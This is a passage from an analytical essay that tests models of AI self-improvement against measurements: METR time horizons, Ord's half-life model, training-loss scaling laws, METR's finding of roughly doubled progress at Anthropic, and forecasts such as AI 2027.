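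The assumption could fail in either direction. Copies of one model may all have the same idea, which would increase duplicated effort and lower *λ*. They can also share everything they learn and don't compete for promotion, which would raise *λ*. Estimates of *β* come from years when people chose the problems, and AI may be much better at some kinds of problem than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to make progress come in spurts, speeding up while AI improves the parts it is good at and then stalling on the rest.

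Still, this analogy is more like the Reynolds analogy between friction and heat than a pair of similar curves, because it specifies which quantities have to correspond, and people can measure them separately. The equation partly passes the Cause test, since AI now does some AI research, but the loop needs it to do much more. The comparison with fission fails that test by itself, because neutrons have nothing to do with research, but it is still a good way to explain why a threshold matters.

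The equation does well on the Intervention test. In the case with *λ* = 0.6 and *r* = 1.2, capability would reach infinity after 7.7 years. If governments halved the available computing power from the start, research would slow by about a third and this would take 11.7 years, but *r* would stay the same and progress would still accelerate. If experiments are the bottleneck, the halving would have a larger effect, because it would also halve the most that any number of AI researchers could achieve. A company could test whether they are by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. They also suggest a cheaper version, in which managers estimate how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

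The equation gets some support on the Other evidence test because its inputs don't come from any observed takeoff. But the published values of *r* fall on both sides of the threshold, so this evidence supports the form of the equation and not any particular *r*. Nobody has yet run the Forecast test. The obvious rival is steady exponential growth, and with *r* = 1.2 the predicted dates of the second doubling would differ by less than two months.

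The equation alone does poorly on the Limits test. In Jones's formula, diminishing returns slow progress but never stop it, so the model has no plateau unless someone adds one. Ord fills this gap by asking how short a generation can get. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

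## Trends measured in AI itself and the search for their cause

Using the equations of self-improvement requires measurements of AI itself. METR publishes the best-known series, which tracks how long a task each new model can complete. That length has risen steadily enough for people to extrapolate the trend, as they once did with Moore's law.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR usually states a model's *time horizon* at a 50% success rate. It devised the measure because models soon score near the maximum on most benchmarks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test was easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR worked around this in four steps.

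1. It combined three sets of tasks, from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that occupy an expert for eight hours.
2. It timed skilled people on the tasks.
3. It ran each model on the same tasks and recorded its successes.
4. It fitted a curve of success against task length and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

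where *P* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the task, *h* the time horizon and *b* the steepness. With a horizon of one hour and *b* = 1, a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to this in early 2025, with a horizon of 59 minutes. The hour is the time a person would need, and the model itself may finish much sooner. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) adds that METR's tasks are tidier than much real work, which involves ambiguity and other people.

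The measurements are careful, but the trend is only a line drawn through them. It has no term for chips, researchers or training methods, so nobody can use it to predict what would happen if one of these changed. The doubling time also depends on where the line starts, and METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives three. The last column uses each of them to project from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to a working month of 167 hours.

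| Models included | Doubling time | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

To choose between dates 17 months apart, we need to know whether something changed in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that two separate trends best described progress on three of its four measures. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, improved two to three times as fast as other models. But within the same few months, companies also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so we can't use the data to separate these causes. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

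The fast trend may also depend on conditions that won't last. *METR Time Horizons* argues that much of AI progress comes from companies buying more chips, and that continuing this growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. The trend therefore partly passes the Limits test, since anyone can watch whether spending levels off.

On the Forecast test, the recent line did well for as long as METR could check it. An 89-day doubling time implied a horizon of about 14 hours by the end of March 2026, and a 196-day doubling time implied about 8. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview that month and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. But by then the models could solve nearly all of METR's tasks, and a model that does so could have a horizon of two days or two weeks. METR's first estimate for the previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 14.5 hours, with a margin of error from 6 to 98 hours,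 and METR now calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* observes that progress at that point could be speeding up or slowing down.

### A half-life for AI agents

Ord tried to explain why models fail more often on longer tasks. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), he supposes that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Statisticians call this a constant *hazard*. The success rate then falls as a radioactive sample decays:

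P = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This pattern makes sense if a long task is a chain of steps and one bad step ruins the result.

Unlike METR's curve, Ord's has no adjustable steepness, so it implies that the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR has published both figures for many models.

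| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard | 80% horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (first estimate) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5 hours | about 3 hours |

The prediction was close for the model Ord examined but too high for later ones. Gus Hamilton has since refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change during a task. He found that it tends to fall, so an agent that has got through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second.

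The hazard could appear to fall even if it were constant within every task, because the long tasks a model completes are mostly of the kind it is good at. Suppose a model has a half-life of 15 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 45 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 10 minutes, whereas Ord's rule gives 14. So his explanation may hold for each kind of task even though it doesn't fit the average.

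The difference matters a great deal for research projects. With a constant hazard, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 160-hour project in about one in a thousand attempts. On METR's curve with *b* = 1, it would succeed in one in eleven attempts.

Ord's model partly passes the Cause test and does better on the Intervention test. If a one-hour task splits into four equal parts, and someone can check each part and allow one retry of each, the success rate should rise from 50% to about 90%. A company could test this now. But while the model explains the shape of each AI model's curve, it doesn't explain why the horizon doubles every few months from one AI model to the next.

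### Laws for training loss

Researchers have a much better grip on one part of AI progress, because they can change its causes and watch the result. When a language model trains, its *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as a network gets larger and trains on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted

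L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is how many adjustable numbers the network has, and *D* is how many tokens, or pieces of words, are in the training text.

Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann's team calculated that Gopher was too large for the amount of training text, and that a network a quarter of the size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, should reach a loss of 1.94 with roughly the same computing power. The network they built, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on most tests. It scored 68% against Gopher's 60% on the 57-subject exam that Alibaba later used for Qwen3.

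These laws do very well on the Intervention test, since experimenters set *N* and *D*. They also pass the Forecast test, because OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The laws are weak on the Cause test, because theorists still disagree about why loss follows a power law. The constants are less secure than the pattern, and a team at Epoch got noticeably different values when it reanalysed the Chinchilla data in 2024.

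Even a law this good doesn't settle how fast AI will improve, because it takes the computing power and the training method as given. Companies decide how much computing power to buy, and researchers look for methods that change the constants in the formula. Self-improvement would work mainly through AI researchers changing the training method, which the law holds fixed. A drop in loss from 1.99 to 1.94 also doesn't show which new tasks the model can do. And the formula doesn't cover the reinforcement learning and longer reasoning that Epoch suspects of causing the recent acceleration.

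Loss could still be a useful record of how fast AI improves. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the *perplexity* of its models improved over the years, and has asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. By this formula, it is 7.3 for Gopher and 6.9 for Chinchilla. If companies also reported the computing power behind each model, outsiders could tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more computing power.

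### METR's search for a cause at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find the cause of a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Until the autumn, outsiders had a good reason to doubt any such acceleration. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. A single point can mislead because a one-time jump looks the same at first as a faster trend. If an index rises ten points a year and a breakthrough adds another ten all at once, the index is up twenty points after a year and the pace seems to have doubled, but in the second year it rises by ten again. Telling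 a jump from a steeper slope therefore requires data from later models.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic gave METR scores for three later, unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could plot even a model that never reached the public. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that these points made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

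METR then considered the other possible causes. Anthropic had trained each model with more computing power than the last, but it had also done so before October 2025. Training compute could explain faster progress only if its growth had sped up, and METR, which saw the internal figures, was confident that it hadn't. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's view that hiring, new data and a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. That left AI as the probable cause of most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% by METR's estimate.

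This kind of elimination can mislead if the list of possible causes is incomplete. The most serious omission is Tadepalli's suggestion, more computing power for experiments. Hiring isn't fully ruled out either, because a company that keeps recruiting faster would get a lasting effect, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The 80% figure is also the judgement of a team that did not all agree, not a calculated result.

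The interviews at least supply a mechanism. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but the figure is less absurd than it sounds, because if AI makes half the work in a project 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster.

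The benchmark figure's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or statistical method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also notes that the benchmarks are close to saturated and cover only well-specified tasks, and that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the change. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

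On the Cause test, METR's account earns more than partial credit for showing that the process is present, but less for showing how strong it is. It can't do well on the Other evidence test while Anthropic withholds most of the best evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other laboratories a roadmap. This worry is reasonable, but it gives Anthropic the most reason to hide the explanation that people most need to check.

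### Measures that seem to disagree

Several other measurements from 2026 seem to contradict METR's. Most of them measure something else.

| Measure | What it tracks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Benchmark scores of one company's models, released or not | 1.9 times the earlier pace since October 2025 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best score among models from all companies | About 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear upturn |
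| OpenAI's research tasks | Length of real tasks that its models complete without help 80% of the time | About 15 minutes, flat from January to July 2026 |
| Anthropic's September post on the pace of AI development | Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress | No sustained doubling due to AI |

Epoch's index accelerated in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes most of that acceleration. The top score across all companies can also rise steadily while a company behind the leader speeds up. Some commentators attribute the difference to unreleased models, but a constant delay in release would not explain it. If the public always got models four months late, Epoch's curve would be four months behind Anthropic's but just as steep. For unreleased models to explain the difference, the delay must be growing, or the change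 must be too recent to appear in Epoch's index.

Naam gives more weight to the OpenAI figures. By Epoch's rule of thumb, five points on its index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so OpenAI's two leading models should manage tasks of about 4 and 11 hours with 80% success. On OpenAI's own research they managed 15 minutes, which is 16 and 44 times shorter. He admits that the tasks are not the same, but the gap is too large to ignore and is the best evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do alone in a laboratory.

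AI could still be speeding up research even though the failure rate has stayed flat. METR found that the gains at Anthropic come mainly from assistance, and a tool that fails one time in five when working alone can still save its user a lot of time. The flat trend is also hard to interpret if researchers choose which tasks to give the model, because they may hand over harder work as models improve, which would keep the failure rate the same.

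The disagreement between METR and Anthropic is partly about arithmetic. On METR's central figures, the pace doubled from 1 to 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. On these figures AI alone did not double the pace, and Anthropic's September finding could be right. If the true pace is nearer 3, which METR also considers possible, the same calculation gives a multiple of about 2.1.

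What Anthropic told the public in August is also disputed. In its published risk report, the company stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thinks the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

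Anthropic has since changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared the threshold met on 10 November, based on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress rather than on anything it had observed in current models. A document dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest released model did not meet the threshold. The declaration is a sensible precaution, but it rests on a forecast and so adds little evidence about what AI is doing now.

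### What would show that AI is driving progress

The direct way to test whether AI speeds up research is to have some researchers work without it. METR has run similar experiments with programmers who maintain open-source software, randomly allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both margins of error included the possibility of no effect.

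The method has since become harder to use. METR (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which AI would help most, because they didn't want to work without it. Others now run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task is hard to define. Surveys are not an adequate substitute. When Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the wording, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

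A company could run a better trial by giving randomly chosen teams last year's model for two months and comparing what they discover. It would have to stop the teams from borrowing one another's results, and it would lose some progress. A less disruptive option is to compare the pace of progress with the dates when each new model became available inside the company. If AI causes the speed-up, progress should get faster some weeks after a better model arrives.

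An intelligence explosion requires each better model to speed up AI progress again. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. If that share keeps rising but progress stays at twice its old pace, the feedback loop from better models to faster progress is weaker than the share suggests. If progress reaches three or four times its old pace without a matching increase in experiments or staff, the speedup will be hard to explain by anything other than that loop.

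According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year before METR's report came out, and METR's own team had not expected a large one. The result is evidence against the view that AI assistance would have little effect, but it doesn't yet support predictions of an explosion, since a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could also double the pace once.

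### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a newer analogy. Noahpinion quotes his argument that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the hardest in mathematics, in 88 hours. Soon afterwards, thezvi reports, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

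Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI excels, where persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields turn up many easy discoveries. Developers can check the answers and give a system thousands of rounds of practice. Once AI matches the best human researchers, he expects progress to get radically faster. Today's systems work at about ten times human speed and never stop, so he estimates that each would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person. (Ten times the speed for 168 hours instead of 40 comes to 42.)

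This analogy is better than most because Patel says what the two fields have in common. The comparison therefore depends on whether AI research has these features.

| What helped in mathematics | Does AI research have it? |
|---|---|
| A computer can check a formal proof without human judgement | Partly. A benchmark score is easy to compute, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one |
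| Systems can practise on huge numbers of problems | Partly. Small coding tasks are plentiful, but each large training run is expensive |
| Nothing outside the computer slows the work down | Partly. It all happens in software, but training can take weeks |
| The problem is stated in advance | Often not. Researchers have to decide which experiment is worth running |

The time it takes to check an idea makes the greatest difference. A system that has an idea in an hour and checks it in a minute can get through about 700 ideas in a month. If each check takes three weeks on a large cluster of chips, the same system gets through one or two, plus any others the company can afford to run in parallel, and thinking faster would hardly help. Patel's comparison is therefore strongest for work such as making code run faster on a given chip, where a test takes minutes, and weakest for new ways of training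 the largest models.

So far the evidence fits that division. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The analogy partly passes the Cause test and does well on the Intervention test, because it implies that making results easier to check should speed up progress. Finding small experiments that reliably predict large ones would remove the main difference between the two fields.

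Patel's argument also covers only the first half of a takeoff, in which developers build an excellent AI researcher. Recent progress in mathematics shows how they might do this quickly. But that progress came from companies training better models, and the proofs did little to improve the next model. Whether an AI researcher would then make progress accelerate depends on the feedback exponent, which can't be estimated from the progress in mathematics.

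### Extrapolating to 2028

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published a joint paper on the pace of AI. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If we count three months of work as 500 hours and start from Opus 4.5, the time horizon would have to double about every five months to reach that length by then. That rate lies between METR's long-run and recent trends, so meeting the date would require no acceleration beyond what METR has already measured.

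The argument does depend on several other assumptions. A 50% success rate on tidy tasks falls short of automation, and Naam's figures suggest a large gap between benchmarks and real research. The word "tentative" is therefore appropriate. The eminence of the people who signed the paper doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue, although two of them work at companies where they can see measurements that others can't.

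In their study for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to plan for a range of outcomes rather than to fix a date. They note that the field has no record of resolved forecasts by which to judge how far to trust new ones. They also want conditional forecasts, of the kind Popper favoured, that show how the date would move if investment or policy changed.

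*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecasts that time horizons will grow hyperbolically. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal objected that a curve of this kind assumes much of its conclusion. If the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10% less time, any number of doublings will fit within 45 months, whether the horizon starts at one minute or one day. The starting measurements barely affect the predicted date of the explosion, so they can't provide much support for it.

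The record so far is mixed. In the scenario's self-assessment of its predictions for 2025, measured progress had run at about 65% of the expected pace. For July 2026, the curve implied an 80% horizon of about 11 hours. METR's figure for Mythos Preview, from a few months earlier, was about 3 hours. Epoch's rule of thumb, which converts from another index rather than measuring the horizon, gives about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

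However, thezvi points out that AI seems to be speeding up research slightly sooner than in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026 and triples it in January 2027. These figures cover only better methods, which the scenario credits with about half of all progress, while more computing power provides the other half. If the pace of total progress doubles while computing power contributes the same amount, progress in methods must triple. METR's estimate for October 2026 would then match the scenario's for January 2027. If AI accounts for only 80% of the increase, it speeds up progress in methods by a factor of 2.6, which is still slightly ahead of the scenario.

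The scenario therefore predicted the process better than it predicted the curve. It named a cause, AI assistance with research, and a rough date by which the effect would be noticeable, and something like it appeared on time at one company. It is impossible to tell from METR's current tasks whether the horizon is also bending upwards. To find out, METR would need many tasks that take people weeks, and would have to pay experts to do them.
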